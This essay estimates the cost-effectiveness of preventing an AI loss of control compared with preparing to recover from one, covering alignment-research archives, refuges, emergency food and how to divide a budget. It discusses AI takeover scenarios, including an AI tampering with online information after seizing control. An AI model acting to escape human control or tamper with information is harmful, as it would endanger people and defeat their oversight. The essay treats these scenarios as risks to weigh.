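Denkenberger and colleagues list several ways a catastrophe could leave later generations worse off. Earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels and minerals, although landfills would contain some of the minerals. The future climate may be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years. Trauma could make later catastrophes such as global totalitarianism more likely, and people with worse values might build an advanced AI system that locks in those values.

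They add that a collapse of industry would delay AI for so long that the bad values might fade first. That argument doesn't apply to a milder AI catastrophe. If people regained control within a year, with their chip factories intact, they could start building powerful AI again while still frightened and perhaps under emergency rule. Values could also improve, since people who had nearly lost everything might cooperate more, but there is little evidence either way.

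The larger problem is that survivors who regain control will probably build advanced AI again, and they could lose control of it a second time. If the probability of a second loss is *q*, and nobody recovers from it, g is at most 1 − *q*.

| Chance of losing control at the first attempt | g if the second attempt is equally dangerous | g if the second attempt is half as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
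| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

So the comparison again depends on *p*, the probability of losing control. A pessimist who expects the second attempt to go like the first should value recovery much less than an optimist does. If prevention gets people safely through to advanced AI, this pessimism reduces only the value of recovery. But some prevention just postpones the danger. A treaty that delays dangerous systems by twenty years leaves people facing the same risk afterwards, so its value needs a similar reduction.

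### Preserving alignment research for the second attempt

One way to raise g is to make sure people know more the second time. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes two ways to do this. The first is an archive, with "alignment backup kits" that people around the world would store in secure places in return for small grants. The second is a set of havens where alignment researchers could go in a crisis and keep working while other residents farmed or fished.

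The proposal compares several ways of storing the archive:

| Medium | Estimated lifetime | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CDs | Perhaps 50 years | Probably unreadable before survivors can build players again |
| Paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | Depends on the paper and ink |
| Arctic World Archive | 1,000 years or more | Hard to reach in the meantime |
| Microsoft's Project Silica | 10,000 years or more | Needs advanced technology to read |

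Rodriguez's best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, so paper could last through a fast recovery but might not survive a slow one. Needing a special device to read a Project Silica archive is less of a drawback than it seems, because nobody needs alignment research until they are close to building AI. By then they should be able to make the device, provided they know what the archive is.

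One commenter thought that keeping experts alive might matter as much as the archive, because later readers may be unable to learn the intuitions that researchers develop over years. That is a reason for havens, but they would cost far more than the archive, and the proposal includes no budget for them.

An archive could be cost-effective. Suppose, as an invented example, that it costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of halving the risk of losing control at the second attempt. If that risk is 10% at each attempt, the chance that people lose control and then recover unaided is 10% × 30% × 30%, or 0.9%. Halving the second risk from 10% to 5% adds 5% of the future's value. The expected gain is therefore 0.9% × 1% × 5%, or 0.045 basis points, at a cost of about $22 million per basis point. If the risk is 50% at each attempt, the archive is 25 times as valuable, because people are five times as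 likely to need it and each use does five times as much good.

The example probably overstates the archive's value. After a mild loss of control, most alignment papers would still be on somebody's computer, and the kits would add nothing. The proposal also concerns a nuclear war or pandemic that comes before advanced AI. After a loss of control, the archive would contain methods that had just failed, and survivors might learn more from a record of how those methods failed.

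The discussion under the proposal also raises a moral problem. One commenter was inclined to think that a huge shock in the near future, such as a nuclear war, might be one of the few remaining ways for humanity to survive advanced AI. The commenter reasoned that AI development needs much more capital than alignment research, so it would slow down more in a poorer world, and that a smaller population might have fewer competing projects. Another commenter asked why people shouldn't worry that someone who believed this would try to cause such a shock.

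That worry applies to any calculation that counts only the long-term future. On such a calculation, a war that killed billions could count as an improvement if it made AI safer. Most people would rightly take this as a reason to give the deaths much more weight, or to rule out some actions whatever the result, but it isn't a reason to reject an archive, which harms nobody.

### Counting only people alive today

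A donor who gives no weight to future generations can compare costs per life saved. Denkenberger and colleagues provide the best-known figures:

| Spending | Cost per expected life saved | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $16 to $12,000 | AI catastrophe |
| Emergency food | $0.20 to $400 | A 10% shortfall in world food production |
| Emergency food, counting one country only | $1 to $20,000 | Nuclear winter |

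On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the first two ranges are about $440 and $9, so emergency food looks roughly 50 times as cost-effective. *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?* gives the background to the food figures, which come from a 2016 study. The model assumes a yearly risk of about 1% that a volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war, extreme weather or a similar event cuts world harvests by a tenth. Such a shortfall would kill about 500 million people, which at that risk averages 5 million a year.

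In the AI model, a risk of about 5.4% of 9 billion deaths also comes to roughly 5 million expected deaths a year over a century. The difference in cost therefore comes from how much each programme is assumed to achieve per dollar. A modest sum for food research and planning is assumed to prevent much of a famine, whereas the AI figure is for money spent after the field's first $3 billion.

These numbers are old, particularly for AI. Denkenberger and colleagues reported the AI range in 2021 and attributed it to unpublished work. Adjusting it for a field of 3,000 researchers gives about $100 to $70,000, though a higher estimate of the risk would bring it back down. More importantly, the food figures concern failed harvests, so they don't measure the cost of saving lives after a loss of control.

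A rough calculation for AI itself has to replace r·g with the share of people whom preparation keeps alive, because on this view saving someone from starvation counts in full even if civilisation would have recovered without them. Suppose that a total loss of control kills half of humanity, in line with Greenblatt's guess, and that a reversible one kills 30%, or 20% with good food and water plans. If 30% of losses of control are reversible and the plans survive half the time, the plans save an average of 1.5% of humanity per loss of control (30% × 50% × 10%). The average death toll without them is 44%, which is the new L.

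On the long-term view, with r at 5% and g at 0.8, the same plans gain 0.6% of the future's value, compared with an L of 0.93. Counting only present people therefore makes society-wide preparation about five times as attractive relative to prevention. It makes refuges less attractive, since 200 people are 0.0000025% of humanity. A donor who counts only present people has almost no reason to fund a bunker but may have good reason to fund emergency food.

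### What governments would pay for

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

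- The package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
- Americans alive today receive about 80% of that, or $517 billion.

The package passes the test without counting future generations or anyone outside the United States. Baum (2015) had already examined how much action against catastrophes people could justify without appealing to the far future. Like Jones's estimate of willingness to pay, the package's result is only as reliable as the assumed effectiveness, and the figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement.

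However, the AI part of the package only has to reduce the risk slightly to be worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and a reduction of 0.15 basis points would justify that spending. That is less than a six-hundredth of the AI risk they assume for the decade.

Refuges fail the same test badly. At $7 million per life, a crew of 200 is worth $1.4 billion, so a $2 billion bunker would not pay for itself even if a catastrophe were certain. Shulman and Thornley therefore call refuges *pure longtermist goods*, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. (A refuge the size of New Zealand would be an exception, because it would protect millions of present people.)

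They still see a way for governments to justify funding refuges. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, as it sometimes does for wilderness that people never expect to visit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Twelve years of that spending would cover the most expensive bunker in Horn's range.

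Nobody seems to have measured whether people would pay the $5, and the survey evidence is mixed. Arguments can change how bad people think extinction would be. In Schubert and colleagues' study, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad, but this rose to 50% when they were prompted to think about long-term consequences and 77% when they were asked to imagine a future much better than the present.

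Arguments about the value of avoiding extinction may not change what people want governments to do. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of Americans in one sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A short course in weighing probabilities against stakes didn't raise the priority people gave to reducing extinction risk. Governments that follow public opinion are therefore likely to favour prevention and society-wide resilience over refuges.

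### If the risk stays high

All the large numbers above depend on the assumption that humanity, once safe, stays safe for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High Risk, Low Reward*, arguing that people who believe existential risk is high should usually think that reducing it is *less* valuable, because whatever they save will probably be lost soon afterwards.

In a simple model where every century carries the same risk of extinction, removing all of this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected future, far less than a billion years. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on), and removing this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1%, the expected number rises from 99 to 100. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk adds a whole century when the risk is 1%, but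 only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

The usual way to avoid this conclusion is to adopt the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In the full version of *High risk low reward*, Thorstad argues that the evidence for this hypothesis is weak.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that risk will never fall close to zero. For example, a 1% chance that civilisation becomes safe and lasts a million centuries adds 10,000 centuries to the expected future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern used, since Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01%, the expected future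 is 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same result, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. These replies are convincing for anyone willing to multiply small probabilities by enormous values, though some people refuse to do this.

A shorter future mostly doesn't affect the choice between prevention and recovery, because it reduces the value of both by the same factor. Refuges can be an exception. If 200 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would need about 1,750 years to reach 8 billion. With a 20% risk of extinction each century, they would have only a 2% chance of surviving that long, so g, the value of recovery relative to avoiding extinction, would be close to 0.02. But if most of the risk comes from advanced technology, a small farming society would be fairly safe until it redeveloped that technology, and g would be much higher.

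Continuing risk may also make people less willing to invest in the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model in which people face both their own deaths and human extinction. Having children partly makes up for their own deaths but not for extinction, so extinction risk makes them more impatient and less inclined to spend on preventing it. This impatience should most discourage spending whose benefits arrive latest, such as spending on a refuge that brings benefits centuries after a catastrophe.

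### Values for *g* and *L*

The comparison depends on the ratio of g to L. The table again uses the assumptions that 30% of losses are reversible and that people would recover unaided from 30% of those.

| View | g | L | g / L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole future counts, and the second attempt carries a 10% risk | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The whole future counts, and the second attempt carries a 50% risk | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
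| Life under an AI's rule is worth 0.4, and a recovered civilisation 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Every century carries a 20% risk, and recovery starts from 200 people | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

For someone who counts the whole future, reasonable values seem to be 0.5 to 0.95 for g and 0.9 to 1 for L. Someone who counts only present people should replace r·g with the share of people whom preparation keeps alive, which is perhaps 1% to 10% for society-wide plans and practically zero for a refuge. They should also use an L of about 0.3 to 0.7. Apart from the last row, the ratio varies by a factor of about two, while the reversible share of the risk varies by a factor of eight.

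## At what values recovery spending beats prevention

Suppose a funder has $1 billion and must choose between prevention and recovery preparedness. The choice depends on whether δ·L is larger than a·s·r·g. Both products are fractions of the future's value, and multiplying either by *p*, the chance of losing control of AI, gives the actual gain. Since *p* multiplies both, it doesn't affect which is larger. If *p* is 10%, a product of 1% means a gain of 0.1% of the future's value. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for AI, so the results below are illustrative and no more reliable than the guesses that go into them.

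### A billion dollars on each side

At the rate in the 2022 researcher model that Denkenberger and colleagues use, $1 billion of prevention removes 3.2% of the risk. With L at 0.9, that scores 2.9%. (This applies the rate for the next dollar to the whole billion. Under logarithmic returns the score would be about 2.5%.)

For recovery preparedness, take three sets of inputs, all with g at 0.8:

- **Hopeful:** a = 25%, s = 30% and r = 30%, which scores 1.8%.
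- **Middle:** a = 30%, s = 50% and r = 5%, which scores 0.6%.
- **Harsh:** a = 5%, s = 5% and r = 30%, which scores 0.06%.

An r of 30% is hard to defend. If survivors had a 50% chance of regaining control without help, preparation would have to raise that to 80%, quadrupling the odds. The middle set uses more favourable values of a and s, and an r of 5%, which is within the 1% to 10% range that seems reasonable for society-wide preparation.

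Each row of the next table changes one assumption about prevention, except the last, which combines two changes. Each cell shows whether recovery or prevention is more cost-effective, and by what factor.

| Prevention assumption | Prevention score | Against hopeful recovery (1.8%) | Against middle recovery (0.6%) | Against harsh recovery (0.06%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model as published | 2.9% | Prevention, 1.6 | Prevention, 4.8 | Prevention, 48 |
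| No spillover factor of 2.3 | 1.3% | Recovery, 1.4 | Prevention, 2.1 | Prevention, 21 |
| Ten times more already spent | 0.29% | Recovery, 6.2 | Recovery, 2.1 | Prevention, 4.8 |
| 3,000 researchers instead of 500 | 0.48% | Recovery, 3.7 | Recovery, 1.2 | Prevention, 8 |
| 3,000 researchers, no spillover | 0.21% | Recovery, 8.6 | Recovery, 2.9 | Prevention, 3.5 |

The third and fourth rows are alternative corrections for the field's growth, so applying both would count that growth twice. The fourth row reflects the field's present size more closely, and in the middle case it shows recovery and prevention spending as almost equally cost-effective.

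L stays at 0.9 throughout the table, although it should rise when a falls. In the harsh case L would be about 0.98, and prevention's lead in the first row would grow from 48 to 53.

Other estimates of prevention fall in the same range. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* quotes an old figure from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The post assumes 30 years of spending and acknowledges that 1% could mean either a hundredth of the risk or a percentage point. If it means a hundredth, $1 billion removes 0.33% of the risk, and recovery is twice as cost-effective as prevention in the middle case. If it means a percentage point off a risk of 10%, $1 billion removes 3.3% of the risk, and prevention is five times as cost-effective as recovery.

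*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. One more career would then lower the risk by 49 in a million in a field of about 350 people, and by about 6 in a million in a field of 3,000. At $6 million a career and a p of 20%, the estimate for 3,000 people comes to 0.48% of the risk per $1 billion, close to the 0.54% from the researcher model with the same headcount. The agreement is weak evidence, because both models start from a guess about the whole field's effect and assume logarithmic returns.

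### The break-even points

Doubling any one of a, s, r and g doubles the recovery score, so the inputs that matter most are those with the largest ratio between their highest and lowest reasonable values. For society-wide preparation, these are r, with a tenfold range, and a, with an eightfold range. On the prevention side, the share of bad scenarios that doubling all safety work would avert has a hundredfold range.

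With a, s and g at their middle values, preparation has to add 24 percentage points to the chance of recovery to match the 2022 model as published. That falls to 4 points with 3,000 researchers in the model, and to less than 2 if the spillover factor is also removed. Both lower thresholds are within the range for society-wide preparation. A refuge, with an r of 0.1% to 2%, falls short of the 4-point threshold even if it costs only $1 billion.

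The price is another weak point, because nobody has estimated how much $1 billion of preparation would raise the chance of regaining control. By the same calculation, the most a funder should pay for the middle programme is about $1.2 billion assuming 3,000 researchers, but only $200 million at the published rate. If the programme needed $10 billion of training, the low end of ALLFED's estimate for emergency food, to reach an r of 5%, prevention would lead about eightfold.

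A bunker does much worse. It scores 0.07% (with a at 30%, s·r at 0.3% and g at 0.8) for a median cost of $2 billion. Spending the same amount on prevention would score about 0.9%, or 13 times as much.

For someone who counts only people alive today, recovery spending can beat prevention. On the earlier assumptions, good food and water plans save 1.5% of humanity per loss of control, and L is 0.44. Prevention then scores 0.24% with 3,000 researchers, so society-wide preparation is about six times as cost-effective if $1 billion pays for it. Even at the published rate, the two are roughly equal.

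### When means and medians disagree

The middle case uses one value for each input, which hides how uncertain they are. Suppose instead that the reasonable ranges for society-wide preparation, and the published ranges in the researcher model, are the 5th and 95th percentiles of independent lognormal distributions. With 3,000 researchers and L at 0.9, $1 billion on each side gives these scores:

| | Recovery preparedness | Prevention |
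|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Mean | 0.46% | 0.51% |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.05% to 1.5% | 0.01% to 2.0% |

Recovery has a 63% chance of being the better choice, but prevention has the higher mean cost-effectiveness because it has a small chance of working extremely well. Denkenberger and colleagues found the same conflict in their 2021 study and considered such probabilities more robust than the ratio of the means. But these probabilities don't measure how much better one option is than the other, and here the means are too close to show which is better.

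The mean and the median can also differ because some people in the field do much more good than others, regardless of uncertainty about AI. *Microdooms* includes a second model in which 10% of the people in the field do 90% of the good. The median professional averts 31 microprobabilities and the average is 286, which is more than the person at the 90th percentile averts. A foundation that pays for a broad sample of the field gets about the average. One that could reliably pick the top tenth would get nine times the average, which would change the comparison more than the spillover factor does. However, the 10% and 90% figures are assumptions, and funders may be much worse at spotting talent than this would require.

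### Benefits in other disasters

Food and water plans could also save people in a nuclear winter or a long blackout, and if those benefits are included, p no longer cancels out. With p at 10%, the middle recovery programme gains 6 basis points from AI alone, while $1 billion of prevention gains 4.8 basis points with 3,000 researchers. The published inputs imply the following gains from the other disasters.

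| Inputs | Disaster | Gain, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2021 | Global loss of industry | 0.4 |
| Midpoints of Buhl's ranges, if governments adopt the plans | Nuclear winter | 0.7 |
| Denkenberger and poll, 2021 | Global loss of industry | 48 |
| Sandberg, 2022 | Nuclear winter | 53 |
| Survey, 2022 | Nuclear winter | 150 |

In the first two rows, counting the other disasters raises the value of the recovery programme by about a tenth. In the last three, the programme is worth 8 to 25 times as much against those disasters as against AI, so a funder who accepts those estimates has reason to pay for emergency food whatever their view of AI. Very little falls between these two groups, so examining the disagreement between Buhl and ALLFED's researchers is more useful for deciding whether to fund resilience than refining a or s.

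These gains come from more than one programme, and only the preparations for a loss of industry would help much after most losses of control over AI. Nobody seems to have estimated prevention's own side benefits in the same units.

With Grilo's inputs, a bunker provides a benefit of 0.13 basis points against pandemics, compared with 0.7 against AI if p is 10%. Counting pandemics therefore makes a bunker about a fifth more valuable, which is far too little to close a thirteenfold gap.

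### What short forecasts do to each side

All the scores so far assume that the spending has time to take effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By that they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything.

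Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. That is a good reason to take the news seriously, but also to doubt any precise date from the same model. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

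Other forecasts vary more widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical. Most of these forecasts are about when very capable AI will arrive, which may be some time before anyone loses control of it.

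Bunkers lose the most value if catastrophe comes early. Suppose that half of the loss-of-control risk comes before the end of 2028, a quarter in the following three years and a quarter after that. A bunker that takes five years to build is ready only for the last quarter, when a is perhaps 10% instead of 30%. Together, these lower the bunker's score from 0.07% to 0.006%.

Emergency plans ready by the end of 2027 would miss about a quarter of the risk if it is spread evenly over the first two years, which would lower the middle score from 0.6% to about 0.45%. The true loss is probably larger, because people could most easily reverse the earliest cases, and plans written in a hurry will be worse.

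Training new researchers also becomes less cost-effective if only the next three years count. If a newcomer spends the first year learning, a third of the salary buys no research. The newcomer also has little time to draw others in, so the factor of 2.3 should be dropped. Together these changes reduce prevention's score from 0.48% to 0.14%, about a third of the score for the hurried emergency plans.

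That doesn't make recovery better than all prevention. Prevention money can also pay for people who are already trained, computing power, or a campaign to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a campaign raised the chance of a successful pause by one percentage point, and the pause removed half of the risk, the campaign would score 0.45%, the same as the emergency plans. A pause could also give other research time to mature, although it would be worth less if it only delayed the danger.

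Short forecasts also leave fewer years in which the preparations could help in other disasters. In the models by Denkenberger and colleagues, having preparations in place one year earlier is worth the following:

| Preparation | Denkenberger's inputs with survey or poll | Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods | 20 basis points | 0.8 basis points |
| Loss of industry | 7 basis points | 0.017 basis points |

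If powerful AI arrives in five years and the food preparations take two years to complete, they are useful for three years. On Sandberg's inputs, three years of protection against other disasters is worth 2.4 basis points, compared with more than 50 over the 75 years he assumed, so AI becomes the main reason to fund the programme. On the survey's inputs, the same three years are still worth 60 basis points, and the other disasters are the main reason to fund it.

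### Whether the changes since 2021 cancel out

In the 2026 exchange about Impact List, Denkenberger argued that the balance between AI safety and large-scale resilience spending probably hadn't changed much since his studies. He accepted that AI was now likely to arrive sooner, which leaves fewer years for nuclear war and pandemics to matter. But he thought AI safety would receive far more than the $3 billion the studies assumed, especially if one counts the pay and shares of safety staff at AI companies. He also thought the yearly risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics had risen.

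To help judge his argument, the next table starts from the published ratios for the last dollar spent on resilient foods and applies one change after another. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change, added to those above it | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Published ratio of resilient foods to AI safety | 6 | 3 |
| Five useful years instead of 20 or 75 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
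| $10 billion spent on AI safety instead of $3 billion | 5 | 0.7 |
| Yearly chance of the other disasters doubled | 10 | 1.3 |
| AI risk of 20% instead of 5.4% | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Denkenberger's claim is fairly accurate through the fourth row, where the survey ratio is a little higher than it began and Sandberg's is a little lower. But his list leaves out the last change. People who have moved their forecasts forward will often have raised their estimate of the AI risk too, and p doesn't cancel in these studies. Including this change puts both ratios well below the published ones, and Sandberg's now favours AI safety.

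Two of the changes are also hard to combine. If only five years remain, the largest philanthropic funders would spend $2.5 billion to $4 billion at their 2026 rate, so most of the $10 billion would have to come from faster growth and from the companies. If the world spends far more than $10 billion on AI safety, it has probably also slowed AI down, so nuclear war and pandemics would stay relevant for longer.

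Preparation for recovering from an AI catastrophe, by contrast, remains useful after powerful AI arrives, because that is when people would need it, but it has to be ready by then. Denkenberger and colleagues already recommended spending most of the money for resilient foods within a few years, because a nuclear war could come at any time. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon make that advice more urgent.

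### How to divide a budget

Splitting the billion between recovery and prevention is usually better than spending it all on one, as assumed so far, because the first steps on a neglected problem can be much cheaper than the last. For the loss of industry, Denkenberger and colleagues suggest first collecting instructions for making hand and animal-drawn tools, then giving those instructions to some governments and to people who own radios and backup power disconnected from the grid. For resilient foods, they would first prepare to reach the right people through mass and social media. After a loss of control, printed instructions would be safer, since an AI system could tamper with anything online.

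The best split is the one at which the next dollar does equal good on both sides. If it did more good on one side, moving a dollar there would raise the total. Suppose that both sides have logarithmic returns. Prevention has already had $18 billion, the cost of 3,000 careers, and its next dollar scores 0.48% per billion. Recovery preparedness for AI has had $10 million, an invented figure, and another $1 billion would produce the middle score of 0.6%. If x and y are the new amounts in billions, the next dollar scores, per billion,

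**8.7% / (18 + x) for prevention**

**0.13% / (0.01 + y) for recovery**

The 8.7% is 0.48% × 18. The 0.13% is 0.6% divided by the natural logarithm of 101, because the new money would raise total recovery spending 101-fold. With $1 billion to divide, the two are equal when about $270 million goes to recovery.

| Split of $1 billion | Prevention score | Recovery score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to prevention | 0.47% | 0 | 0.47% |
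| $730 million to prevention, $270 million to recovery | 0.35% | 0.43% | 0.78% |
| Half to each | 0.24% | 0.51% | 0.75% |
| All to recovery | 0 | 0.60% | 0.60% |

The even split between recovery and prevention achieves 96% of the best result, so a funder doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Spending everything on only one of them falls much further short.

The best split depends heavily on the inputs. Recovery should get about $810 million of the billion with the hopeful recovery score, and about $18 million with the harsh one. If prevention has received only $3 billion, as in the published model, recovery should get about $50 million in the middle case and nothing in the harsh case.

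These results rely heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which won't hold if early money for recovery goes into plans that nobody adopts. The rule also doesn't work for a bunker, which a funder has to pay for in full. On the figures above, the $2 billion would do more good elsewhere.

The best budgets for prevention and recovery can be unequal even when the next dollar brings the same return in each, because the cost of halving a risk can differ greatly between layers of defence. In the example, the best split brings total spending to $18.7 billion on prevention and $280 million on recovery, a ratio of 67 to 1. Denkenberger and colleagues, however, take defence in depth to mean that funding prevention, response and resilience equally is usually best, a stronger claim than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made.

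*Introducing Impact List* acknowledges that the site doesn't yet distinguish average from marginal effectiveness or account for donations displacing one another, so its ranking doesn't show where a small donor's next dollar would do the most good. On the middle inputs, when recovery has received only $10 million, the next dollar for recovery does about 27 times as much good as the next dollar for prevention. Someone with $5 million would then do the most good by giving all of it to recovery. If the harsh inputs and the published rate for prevention are right, the same donor would do about twice as much good by giving it all to prevention instead.
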